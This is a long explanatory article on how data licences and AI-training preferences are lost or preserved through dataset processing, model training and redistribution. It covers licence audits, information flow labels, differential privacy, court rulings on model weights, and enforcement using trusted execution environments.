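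Zhao and colleagues let the author of each processing step write its flow rules. Some earlier systems relied on the data's provider to specify in advance what would happen to every derived dataset, which a provider can't do when strangers will process the data in unforeseen ways. But letting authors write the rules also lets them remove someone else's restriction. For example, if an author wrongly declares that a program deletes the sensitive column, the system drops the duty to report even though the column remains.

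Most flow rules for the news article would be easy to write, because extraction, filtering and tokenisation would propagate "train-ai=n". For a program that rewrites articles, whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether the restriction still applies to text that shares the article's facts but few of its words, and Dr.Aid can carry out either decision.

The system also assumes that data arrives with rules attached and that someone has written flow rules for each program. It reads the record of a finished workflow and lists the resulting obligations, but leaves people to carry them out.

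### What licence audits found

Researchers have measured the loss of licences more thoroughly than the loss of other restrictions, because Hugging Face and the software platform GitHub display licence labels publicly. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine learning experts, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. The group traced each dataset to its creators and compared the creators' terms with the labels on popular hosting sites. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the labels they gave were wrong. Some labels were more permissive than the creators had intended.

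Even a correct label may not be enough for lawful reuse. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 allow almost any use of a work, but anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence text and copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked how often this information was present. They started with the metadata of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, identified the datasets the models' makers reported using, and searched GitHub for programs that load the models. After dropping models and programs that no user had marked as a favourite, they had 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset to a model and then to an application.

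They first took chains where all three items had a permissive label and checked each item for both the licence text and a copyright notice. For the few datasets and models that had both, they then checked whether the copyright notice reappeared in the next item of any chain.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Datasets with licence text and notice | 23 of 1,015 (2.3%) |
| Models with licence text and notice | 132 of 4,077 (3.2%) |
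| Applications with licence text and notice | 12,172 of 16,408 (74.2%) |
| Dataset-to-model links that keep the dataset's notice | 16 of 58 (27.6%) |
| Model-to-application links that keep the model's notice | 121 of 2,104 (5.8%) |
| Applications that keep both notices, where both existed | 12 of 27 (44.4%) |

The figure for dataset notices is based on only 58 links. If those links were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%, but the uncertainty is larger because they come from only about two dozen datasets. The software also searched for the exact wording of each notice, so it would miss a credit that someone had rephrased.

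The figure for model notices comes from a larger sample but probably overstates the number of violations. A program can contain only a model's name and download the model from Hugging Face when it runs. The program's author then hasn't passed on a copy of the model and may not owe a notice. Jewitt and colleagues don't claim that each missing notice breaks a licence, and whether a dataset's licence binds a model is a separate legal question. Their figures do show that someone who looks at an application usually can't find out whose work it relies on.

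In July 2026 the same group published *Don't Trust the Label*, which examines whether the kind of licence survives. It uses "licence laundering" to mean either giving a licence label to something built on unlicensed material or replacing one kind of licence with another. The popular language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 carries a permissive label, but of the 21 training datasets its makers list, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

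The study sorted licences into broad categories and followed 232,270 chains. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. The share of datasets without one may be different, because a popular dataset appears in thousands of chains. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases where a model built on unlicensed data had a licence label. One was ImageNet-1K, an image dataset that developers had used for 243 of the models, 208 of them with a declared licence. Getting clear terms for a few such datasets would therefore fix much of the problem.

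The other 87,639 chains had a declared licence at every stage. Where the dataset had a permissive licence, the application did too in 95.1% of cases. For every category with stronger conditions, the figure was below 7%. Share-alike terms, for example, reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains. Developers used wukong100m, a dataset whose licence bans commercial use and adaptations, for 89 models, none of which kept these restrictions.

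Most software developers choose a permissive licence for their own work whatever they build on, so when a dataset's licence is also permissive, the labels often match by coincidence. These matches therefore don't show that developers are more careful with permissive licences. The low figures are better evidence, because they cover datasets whose terms differ from the usual choice, and most developers still chose a permissive licence.

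Restrictions also seem more likely to survive when people are familiar with the licence. Copyleft licences, which come from software and require derived software to stay open on the same terms, survived 0.9% of the steps from dataset to model but 39% of the steps from model to application. Licences written for machine learning, which may ban uses such as surveillance, survived 55.8% of the first step and 4.2% of the second. Of 321 licensed applications built on StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 had dropped its use restrictions from their own labels.

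### How much of the loss is neglect?

Most of the loss these audits found was avoidable, because a licence notice is a small text file and copying it takes no new technology. Jewitt and colleagues cite earlier research that found incomplete licences in 7% to 15% of packages in three large software collections. Strangers copy and combine these packages too, but software developers have long-standing habits and tools that check licences automatically.

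The design of Hugging Face probably explains much of the difference. Its users describe a model or dataset on a summary page and choose a licence from a list, while GitHub users expect to find a licence file among the project's files. Lack of resources is a weaker explanation, because even among 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

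Developers could avoid most of the losses in preprocessing by keeping a policy column. They have had little reason to, because nobody required one and it doesn't improve the model. The problem is technical when somebody has already copied plain text without its terms, or when synthetic text no longer resembles its source, because even a careful developer may then have no restriction to find.

The audits can't show how much of the loss each cause accounts for across the industry. Both cover only models whose makers declared their training data, a small minority on Hugging Face, and those makers may be more careful than average. Both also exclude companies' private models, and neither traced a preference such as "train-ai=n" from a web page into a training set. Measuring how often such preferences are lost would require comparing a finished dataset with the robots.txt files and response headers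 in the crawl archive.

Better tools would help with the avoidable part. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing what software contains, can already describe a chain of datasets, models and applications. But according to *Don't Trust the Label*, no tool fills in these lists automatically. The study recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of everything a model was built from and warn users when those licences conflict.

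## Does a trained model inherit the restrictions on its data?

A developer who keeps a policy for every document still has to decide which policies apply to the finished model. A copied file can keep the original's terms, but a model isn't a copy of its training data, so the developer needs another rule.

The table that Pretschner's group built could follow a song from file to file because each file either held the song or didn't. Training mixes documents together much more thoroughly. At each step, the software takes a batch of text sequences, measures how badly the model predicts the tokens in them, and calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

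new weights = old weights − η × average gradient over the batch

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

If a batch has 1,000 sequences and one comes from the news article, the article supplies one of the 1,000 gradients that are averaged to update billions of weights. The next gradient is computed from the updated weights, so it also depends slightly on the article. After hundreds of thousands of steps, no weight comes from the article alone. Models do memorise some passages, especially ones that recur in the training data, but it is still hard to identify the weights that store them. The simplest option is therefore to give the whole model one label.

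### Labels that pass from inputs to outputs

Information flow control has a rule for choosing that label. In 1976, Dorothy Denning described a system that gives every file and program a security class and lets information move only to an equal or higher class. A program could copy a secret report into a top-secret file, but not into a public one. In 1997, Andrew Myers replaced the fixed ranking with labels that different owners can define.

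*CamFlow* (Pasquier, Singh and colleagues, 2015) adapted this approach to cloud services, using sets of tags as labels. In one example, a hospital monitors a patient, Bob, at home, and his sensor readings are tagged "medical" and "bob". Data can flow to a program only if the program's label includes all the data's tags, and anything the program creates inherits its label. A program that compares Bob's readings with another patient's therefore needs both patients' tags, and its report will carry them too.

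The same rule can cover usage restrictions. Suppose a dataset contains a Wikipedia article tagged "credit" and "share-alike" and an essay tagged "non-commercial". Anything computed from both gets all three tags, because the output's label is the union of the input labels.

If the labels list permitted uses instead of restrictions, the output gets only the uses that every input permits. For example, if one hospital allows its scans to be used only for lung cancer research and another only for heart disease research, a model trained on both sets of scans has no permitted use.

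### One restricted document is enough

Strict inheritance never loses a restriction, but it restricts nearly every model. Suppose 0.1% of documents on the web are for non-commercial use only, and a developer trains on a random sample of 10,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one such document is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. Real training sets are far larger. With ten million documents, the developer would have an even chance of avoiding the restriction only if it applied to about one document in 14 million.

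Researchers in information flow control call this problem label creep. A model whose training data includes one non-commercial essay gets the same label as a model trained only on non-commercial text, so the label doesn't help anyone choose between them. Developers would probably ignore a rule that made almost every general-purpose model non-commercial.

A developer who knows the policies before training can filter out the restricted documents. Otherwise, someone has to justify removing a tag, or the developer has to keep restricted data out of the shared weights.

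Removing a tag is called declassification. In CamFlow, a trusted program might check patients' consent, anonymise their records and then remove the tag that kept the records from researchers. Only a program with the right privilege can remove a tag. The tag's creator gets that privilege, and it doesn't pass to others along with the data. By the same logic, a developer can't cancel the newspaper's "train-ai=n" by processing the article unless the newspaper agrees that the processing is good enough.

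### Differential privacy limits influence, not use

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied these ideas to machine learning in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023). They use the example of a writing assistant shared by coworkers, some of whom know about a secret project. The assistant should learn from the coworkers' documents without revealing the project to the others. Each document has a label listing the people who may read it.

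Their strictest goal is non-interference. For a group of people U, let D be all the documents and D_U the ones that everybody in the group may read. A system *f* that answers a question *x* satisfies non-interference if, for any two collections D and D′ and any set S of possible answers:

if D_U = D′_U, then Pr[*f*(*x*, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[*f*(*x*, D′, U) ∈ S]

In other words, adding, changing or deleting documents that the group can't read makes no difference to the answers it gets.

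A model trained on everyone's documents fails this test. One possible remedy is differential privacy, which requires that the result of training would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. Let D and D′ now differ only in that person's data. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[*f*(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*f*(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. In practice, the training software limits how much each person's data can contribute to each training step and adds random noise.

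Suppose a model trained without Bob's records has a one-in-a-million chance of stating his diagnosis correctly. Ignoring δ, which developers set very low, adding his records could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million when ε is 1, or about 2.2% when ε is 10. Wutschitz and colleagues note that only values of ε up to about 1 give meaningful protection in theory, although values up to 10 have reduced the success of known attacks.

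If the operator decides that ε is small enough, it can treat training as declassification and release the model to everyone. But the protection weakens when several people's documents contain the same information. If 20 people each contribute a document about the secret project, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each person becomes ε = 20 for the group, which protects almost nothing. Removing duplicate documents helps, but it misses the same information expressed in different words.

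Differential privacy also reduces accuracy, and each new model trained on the same data uses up more of a fixed privacy budget. Once the budget is gone, the developer can't use that data in an update.

Even very strong differential privacy doesn't satisfy a ban on training. The newspaper uses "train-ai=n" to refuse any change to a generative model's parameters, however small. Differential privacy satisfies non-interference only if ε and δ are both zero, which a developer can achieve only by ignoring the restricted data altogether.

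Differential privacy also limits what a model learns from one contributor, but not what it learns from many. A model could learn to write news from a million articles even if no single article had a noticeable effect. This protection may be enough for a patient who fears that a model will reveal a diagnosis, but it does little for a newspaper that fears competition from the model or wants payment for its articles.

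### Separate models, or documents looked up when needed

A developer can achieve non-interference by training a separate model for each group of people, using only documents that everyone in the group may read. The number of groups grows too fast for this to work in a large company. Three people can form seven groups, and 20 people can form more than a million. The developer also has to retrain models whenever someone gains or loses access to a document.

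Usage restrictions may need fewer models, because many documents share the same terms. Developers can also train separate parts of one model for different labels and use only the permitted parts, which avoids building complete copies. Wutschitz and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tiwari and others that does this. FlexOlmo, a model the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, extends the idea to organisations that each train a part on their own data.

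Wutschitz and colleagues prefer retrieval. They train the model only on public data and keep the restricted documents in a separate, searchable collection. When someone asks a question, the system searches the documents that person may read and gives the most relevant passages to the model along with the question. Because the restricted documents never affect the weights, each answer needs only the labels of the passages that went into it. A change of permission takes effect as soon as someone updates the document's label.

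The researchers tested this by treating article authors as users who could read only the scientific articles they had written or co-written. They gave GPT-3 the beginning of an article's abstract and had it predict the rest. One dataset had 39,708 journal articles. The other had preprints from after October 2021, which GPT-3 was unlikely to have seen in training.

They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. These are the results when the model received the first 10% of each abstract:

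| Method | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without the private articles | 10.9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on all the articles | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Retrieval from the authors' other articles | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval from a random author's articles | 11.2 | 13.2 |

Retrieving passages from the authors' other articles reduced perplexity by 11% for the journal articles and 16% for the preprints. The gains were larger when the system could also retrieve the body of the article whose abstract it was predicting, but that is an easier task. Passages from a random author made the predictions slightly worse, so the benefit came from relevant information rather than extra text.

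On a smaller sample of 50 abstracts from each set, the team also fine-tuned a separate model on the articles available to each abstract's authors. Given the same articles and the first 10% of the abstract, retrieval did about as well as fine-tuning for the journal articles (8.4 against 8.5, where lower is better) and better for the preprints (8.5 against 10.6).

The experiment is less informative about differential privacy. GPT-3's fine-tuning service didn't offer it, so Wutschitz and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning as an upper limit on how well a private model could do. But ordinary fine-tuning gave worse preprint results than no fine-tuning, so a private model that learned nothing from the articles would have exceeded that limit.

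The bigger problem for publishers is that Wutschitz and colleagues label the original training data as public because anyone may read it. The news article is also public in that sense, but its publisher refuses to allow training on it. A system could therefore protect every confidential document and still ignore "train-ai=n". To respect usage restrictions, the developer would have to train the base model only on documents that may be used for training.

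Retrieval also needs its own permission, because it counts as "AI use" in Keller and Thomson's vocabulary. A newspaper can refuse training but allow AI use, and then retrieval solves the problem. If it refuses both, moving the article from the training set to a searchable collection doesn't help.

### Courts disagree about whether weights contain copies

Under information flow control, a trained model inherits the restrictions on any data that influenced its weights. In copyright cases, courts have considered the narrower question of whether the weights contain a copy of the work.

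The leading British case is the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training on millions of its images without permission. As the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains, Getty dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that it had taken place in the United Kingdom.

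Getty then argued that the model was an "infringing copy". British law forbids people to import or distribute such a copy if they know or have reason to believe that it infringes. Stability AI replied that only a physical object could be an infringing copy, and that the weights contained no copy of any photograph.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that a downloadable file can be an infringing copy, but agreed with Stability AI that the model's weights were not one. Getty's photographs had changed the weights during training, but the weights had never stored any of them. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* contrasts the weights with a memory chip in an earlier case, which became an infringing copy because it briefly held copied material. The copies that Stability AI made on its computers during development didn't make the finished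 weights an infringing copy.

Getty had accepted that the weights stored no copies, so the judge didn't have to decide how the law treats a model that has memorised a photograph. Her ruling that a file can be an infringing copy might help a claimant who could prove memorisation. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, so the reasoning about weights may change.

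A German court ruled for the copyright owners a week after the British judgment. GEMA, an organisation that manages music rights, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies because people could retrieve them, even though the model stored them as probability values rather than plain text.

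OpenAI couldn't rely on Europe's exception for text and data mining either. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that the exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not the memorisation of lyrics in the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany and held it liable for damages.

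That order is hard to follow without replacing the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised that removing training data from a model is difficult, but still required providers to prevent further infringement. A filter might stop the lyrics from appearing in answers, but it wouldn't remove them from the weights. OpenAI's case is now pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

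Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court stretched "reproduction" too far by applying it to memorisation that occurs as a side effect of training. This objection seems strongest when a model can produce only scattered phrases from a work. It is weaker when someone can retrieve most of a song's lyrics from the model, since a compressed file also stores lyrics as numbers and is plainly a copy.

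The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the British judge relied on a fact the parties had agreed on, which the German court rejected for a different model and different works. Under the reasoning of both courts, a model's weights don't become a copy of a news article that the model learned from but didn't memorise. If the appeals leave this reasoning in place, copyright will restrict far fewer models than strict inheritance would.

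A developer can still be liable for the training itself. In September 2026, a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Liability for a model's output is a separate question. In Like Company's case against Google, the adviser to the EU's Court of Justice suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, as Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports.

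These distinctions matter to anyone who builds on someone else's model. If a developer broke the law by training on the newspaper's article, the newspaper could sue the developer. But if the weights contain no copy of the article, copyright might not restrict what another company does with the model after downloading them.

### Licences that mention models

A data owner can use a licence or contract to set terms for models trained on the data, without waiting for courts to decide whether a model counts as a copy. Many older licences don't include such terms because their drafters were thinking of people who republish or adapt a work.

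The Montreal Data License, which Misha Benjamin, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2019, was an early attempt to fill this gap. It separates rights over the data, such as the right to label or distribute it, from rights over models trained on it. An owner can separately allow or forbid benchmarking models on the data, doing research with it, publishing the results, using a trained model internally, selling the model's outputs and selling the model.

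This is much clearer than "non-commercial". A hospital could let a company train a model on its scans and use the model internally, but not sell it. If the company does give the model to someone else, the hospital has to rely on the company to impose the same terms on the recipient.

Some model developers write that duty into the licence for the weights. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a research paper that used models from several companies, describes the terms for derived models. Anyone who distributes a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 must follow Meta's rules on naming, attribution and acceptable use. Google's Gemma-2 licence also includes notices and restrictions, although the accompanying code is under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence.

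Terms can also differ within one family of models. Three Qwen2.5 models in the paper, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, have the Apache-2.0 licence, but the version with 3 billion has a research licence that bans commercial use. A developer who checks the licence of one version and downloads another could easily get the terms wrong.

Conditions on a model are easier to pass on than conditions on its training data, because someone who fine-tunes Llama, for example, starts from a particular file and can find its licence. The licence audits found that many developers drop the terms anyway. A model's licence, like FineWeb's, also covers only the rights that its developer can grant.

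### How one developer handled conflicting terms

The developers of a small Tamil model faced this problem in October 2026. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a model with 2.53 billion parameters that they trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. They wanted anyone to be able to use it, including for commercial work, so they released it under Apache-2.0. Some of the training material had other terms:

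| Material | Terms that might affect the model |
|---|---|
| Tamil translation of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | Its page states the GPL-3.0 licence, but the original has a non-commercial licence |
| Text that Bodhan AI's model extracted from scanned books | A model trained "substantially" on this output counts as a derivative |
| Text that Sarvam AI's service extracted from scanned books | Using the output to train AI models requires written permission |

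Under the original Alpaca dataset's terms, models trained on it should also be used only for research. The GPL permits commercial use and forbids extra restrictions, so under strict inheritance no single licence could satisfy both sets of terms.

Kumaresan and colleagues argue that a model trained on a dataset isn't a copy or adaptation of it, so the dataset's licence doesn't carry over. They acknowledge that the law hasn't settled this and that the argument doesn't work for the two text-extraction tools, whose terms are conditions for using a tool or service. A company can forbid customers to train on its output whether or not the resulting model is a copy.

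Text from those tools made up 0.27% of the tokens in the main stage of training and 0.89% in the final stage. Altogether, it came to about 175 million tokens, or 0.35% of the total. The word "substantially" in Bodhan AI's terms implies a threshold, and 0.35% may well fall below it. Sarvam AI's terms have no threshold. The team asked both companies for permission, but neither had granted it by 26 October.

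The team listed the material in a NOTICE file that accompanies the model, so that users can judge the terms for themselves, and is seeking legal review. Most developers do far less. But each user still faces a legal question that the developers couldn't answer, and asking for permission before training would have been safer. The file can also be lost when others redistribute the model. Apache-2.0 requires them to keep such notices, but Jewitt and colleagues found that they often don't.

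The released chat model's fine-tuning data doesn't include the Alpaca translation, but its base model was trained on the whole translation. Under strict inheritance, the chat model would still carry Alpaca's terms, as would every model built from it.

### Passing restrictions on with the model

Agaram's developers had to write their notice by hand. Zhao and colleagues propose that software derive the model's policy automatically, and they set four other requirements. People with an interest in the data should be able to write precise policies themselves, and others should be able to add new concepts to the policy language. Policies should by default admit future users who meet the conditions. Software should be able to check several policies together.

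Zhao and colleagues stress that data moves in cycles. A company trains a chatbot, people talk to it, and the company may use those conversations to train the next model. Checking the rules only when assembling a dataset would miss this later collection. They therefore want software to check policies whenever anyone uses the data or the model, and suggest keeping signed records of those uses.

The proposal avoids label creep only if someone writes a sensible rule for the training step. A rule that copies every restriction to the model would restrict nearly all models, while one that copies none would let developers remove any restriction by training on the data. The best rule probably depends on the restriction's purpose. For example, a hospital might drop a confidentiality condition if training meets a privacy standard the hospital has approved, but keep a ban on selling models trained on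 its scans. Software can apply such rules only after the hospital agrees to them.

Keller and Thomson's September 2026 draft includes a simpler requirement in section 3.3, though the working group may still drop that requirement under issue 245. To comply with publishers' training preferences, a developer who distributes a model would also have to pass on all the preferences attached to the training data. The developer could describe the full range of those preferences or state which uses of the model are consistent with them.

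A short table could describe the full range of preferences. A developer of a general-purpose model who follows the preferences has already excluded every document that disallows training. That leaves 18 of the vocabulary's 27 possible combinations, so the table would need only 18 rows, each showing how many documents had that combination. It wouldn't identify the documents, but it would avoid reducing billions of different preferences to the strictest one.

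It is less clear what a recipient should do with the table. Suppose a publisher allows training but refuses AI use. The refusal may have no effect on someone who runs the finished model, because they don't give it the publisher's article. It would be more helpful for the developer to state which uses are consistent with the preferences, but the developer would then have to interpret what the publishers meant.

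Stating the data's restrictions when releasing a model would be most useful for models with a limited purpose. For example, a newspaper that sets "train-ai=n, search=y" lets a search company train a link-ranking model on its articles. If the company later releases the model without stating that limit, another developer could fine-tune it into a chatbot without knowing that the newspaper had refused this use.

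## Can a training system be built to enforce the restrictions?

A developer who receives a model with a restriction attached can still ignore the restriction. To enforce it, a system has to make prohibited uses of the data or model impossible, or at least very difficult. Engineers can now build such systems for some restrictions, using processors that hide data from the people who run them. These systems work much better for data that developers can't get elsewhere, such as hospital scans, than for news articles that anyone can copy.

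### Giving the key to a program instead of a company

Under the 2011 sticky-policy protocol, a recipient who had unlocked a record could do anything with it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids this by decrypting the data where the recipient can't read it. A TEE is an isolated area of a processor, and the hardware encrypts its memory with keys the operating system never gets. The machine's operator can start or stop a program there but can't read its data or change it unnoticed.

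The data's owner also needs to know which program is running. The processor proves this through attestation, in which it computes a hash of the program at launch and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A hospital could use attestation to control its scans as follows.

1. The hospital encrypts the scans. It gives the key to a key service, along with the hash of a training program it has approved.
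2. A laboratory copies the encrypted scans to a rented server and starts the program in a TEE.
3. The processor signs the program's hash, and the program sends the signed hash to the key service.
4. The service checks the signature and the hash. If both are correct, it sends the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.
5. The program decrypts the scans, trains the model and releases only what its code allows.

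The laboratory never holds readable scans. If an employee edits the program to save a copy of them, its hash changes and the service does not send the key.

Even with a TEE, the hospital still has to trust somebody. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, explains that a TEE makes cheating harder but not impossible, because the company that runs the server could work with the chip's manufacturer to break the protection.

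### Styx: policies that pass from data to model

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine TEEs with sticky policies in *Styx*. (Shixuan Zhao is not the Zhao who worked on Dr.Aid.) They wanted to avoid relying only on approved hashes, because every hospital would then have to examine every version of every training program, and many programs are proprietary. Styx therefore runs the training program in a sandbox inside the TEE. The program can perform any computation there, but it can read and write data only through Styx's own code, which anyone can inspect.

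The hospital's software puts the scans, their policy and facts such as the number of records into one package and encrypts it. Only an identifier and the key service's address stay readable. The policy sets conditions on the input data, the program and the output.

The training program lists the packages it needs. Styx gets the keys through attestation, decrypts the packages and checks all their policies together. The program can read the scans only if every policy allows it.

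**Checking the output.** After training a model, the program proposes a policy for it. Styx compares this policy with the output conditions on the scans. If they match, Styx encrypts the model and its policy in a new package.

Checking the policies together lets hospitals set conditions on the mixture of data. In Zhao and colleagues' example, each of three hospitals limits its own share of the training set:

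| Hospital | Records | Highest share it allows | Share if all three take part | Share if C drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 50% | 66.7% |
| B | 50 | 30% | 25% | 33.3% |
| C | 50 | 40% | 25% | None |

Training can start with all three hospitals. Without C, both A and B exceed their limits, so Styx blocks the program from reading any records.

The finished model belongs to a body that the three hospitals jointly control. Only those hospitals may use it, through approved programs for queries and fine-tuning. A gets ten queries a minute and the others get five each. If A fine-tunes the model on its own private records, A can add a rule that only A may use the new version. But A can't share that version with an outside hospital, E. If A adds a rule that allows E, the original rule still blocks E, and if A deletes the original rule, Styx won't release the new model.

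This is strict inheritance, but it doesn't cause label creep here because the hospitals agree on compatible terms before training. A developer who scrapes pages from millions of strangers can't get them to agree on terms in advance.

Programs still need approval even with the sandbox. In the example, the hospitals specify each program by its hash. This makes sense for queries because the answers leave Styx in readable form. Styx can check who receives an answer, but not whether a malicious program has hidden a patient's record in it.

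Zhao and colleagues measured these costs:

| Step | Cost | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| First key request, with attestation | About 135 milliseconds | Training a classifier on breast cancer data |
| Policy check before reading data | About 2 milliseconds | The same |
| Policy check and packaging of the model | About 2 milliseconds | The same |
| Running code in the sandbox | 2.2 times as long | A set of general computing tasks |
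| Running code in a trusted library outside the sandbox | 1.03 times as long | Running six existing models |

The classifier was a support vector machine, which is much simpler than a language model, and the team trained it on a small public dataset. Styx doesn't yet work with graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation for large models. In a training run that lasts days, the few milliseconds for policy checks would hardly matter, but a sandbox that doubled the running time would add days. Avoiding that slowdown means moving code out of the sandbox and trusting it.

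### Access policies in Google's analytics system

Google already uses a related design in production. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that produces statistics from data on people's phones. The system runs a small language model but doesn't do large-scale model training.

One use was to find out which topics people record with Google's Recorder app. The phone encrypts a transcript and uploads it with an access policy. On Google's servers, a language model with 4 billion parameters assigns the transcript a topic. Other programs then count the topics and add noise to achieve differential privacy. The language model and these programs all run in TEEs, and Google's analysts see only the noisy counts.

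The access policy has three levels:

- The top level lists the processing pipelines that may use the upload.
- The second level lists the permitted versions of each pipeline.
- The third level specifies the exact programs in each version, the order in which data passes between them, and their privacy settings.

In one example, the policy allows each upload to contribute to at most one result and fixes the values of ε and δ. Many copies of a program each add up part of the data, and a final program combines the sums and adds the noise. The partial sums are also encrypted, and the key service gives their key only to the program that the policy lists as the next step, so Google can't skip the noise by sending the sums somewhere else.

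The key service itself runs in a TEE. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the service's software and the access policy appear in a public log. This prevents Google from secretly giving some phones a different policy. Anyone can rebuild the programs from their published source code and compare the hashes.

The service keeps a record of past use, so it can block a program from using an upload again. Google can't bypass this limit by restarting the service with an empty record, because that would also destroy the keys.

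The design also gives a practical way to carry out a deletion date. When a key reaches its expiry date, the service erases it, which makes every encrypted copy of the upload unreadable. A program can't get the key to its input if that key expires before the key to its output, which stops an honest program from accidentally keeping derived data too long. However, Cheu and colleagues say outsiders can't verify the deadline, because the service relies on a clock that Google controls.

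### Bringing the program to the data, or the data to the model

*The Data Station* (Castro Fernandez, Chard and colleagues, 2020) proposes keeping the data in one place and letting people send computations to it. One of its examples is sudden cardiac death, which kills 300,000 Americans a year, most of them without known risk factors. Researchers could look for warning signs in heart recordings, but they have to negotiate a separate agreement with each hospital.

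With a Data Station, the hospitals would upload their recordings, and nobody could download them. A researcher would describe a task, such as training a classifier that is at least 80% accurate on a test set. The Station would search for suitable recordings, combine them and train the classifier. The classifier would also stay in the Station, where the researcher could query it. Each hospital could decide whether others can find its data, who may use it, and whether the Station may combine it with other data.

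The Station could also find and delete every model derived from a patient's recording, because it would have a record of each model. But the hospitals would have to trust whoever runs the Station, unless the operator used protected hardware. Researchers would also have to choose data without seeing it, which is difficult when the data is messy or poorly described.

*Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) takes the opposite approach, in which private data goes to the model's developer. "Props" is short for "protected pipelines". Suppose Alice wants to contribute her health record to a company that trains a diagnostic model. If she sends a PDF, the company can't tell whether she has altered it. An ordinary secure web connection to the hospital's website doesn't help, because it doesn't give Alice a signed copy of the page that she could show to others.

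With a prop, Alice uses an app to log in to the hospital's website and fetch the record. The app then produces a proof that the record came from there. Either a TEE or a purely cryptographic method can provide this proof. The hospital doesn't have to change its website or even know about the app. Alice can also remove her name and address first, and the proof then shows that she changed nothing else.

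A prop lets Alice control what she sends, but not what the company does with it afterwards. To control that as well, she would need the company to train in a TEE or a similar system. Juels and Koushanfar leave the app's developer to enforce the rules on sharing. Props and Styx could therefore work together, with a prop proving that the record is genuine and Styx restricting its use.

### Training on protected GPUs

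Until recently, most TEEs protected only a computer's main processor, which is too slow to train large models. Nvidia has extended the protection to its GPUs, but data must stay encrypted whenever it moves between chips, which slows training.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which each GPU has a copy of the model and works on different data. During each step, the GPUs exchange gradients to keep their copies identical. With *n* GPUs, each exchange requires 4(*n* − 1) rounds of encryption or decryption on every GPU. The language model GPT-2-XL needs 142 exchanges per step, so with four GPUs, each GPU performs 142 × 12 = 1,704 rounds per step.

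On four GPUs, protected training took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With fewer, larger messages, GPT-2-XL took about three times as long. Nvidia hadn't released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so the team imitated the encryption with its own code.

The real system turned out to be much faster. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two models on a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs:

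| Model | Slowdown from protection |
|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. With a 13% slowdown, a 30-day training run would take about 34 days, which a hospital consortium could probably accept. The two studies used different chips and split the work between GPUs differently, so the encryption code may not explain the whole difference between their results. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured how much the protection slowed training but not how secure it was.

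The results don't extend to the largest models, which developers train on many machines at once. Nvidia's protection blocks the direct route that GPUs normally use to send data to other machines. The data has to pass through the main processors over a much slower encrypted connection, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this would delay training. For now, protected GPUs are a realistic option for fine-tuning a medium-sized model on one machine, but they haven't been shown to be practical for training a frontier model.

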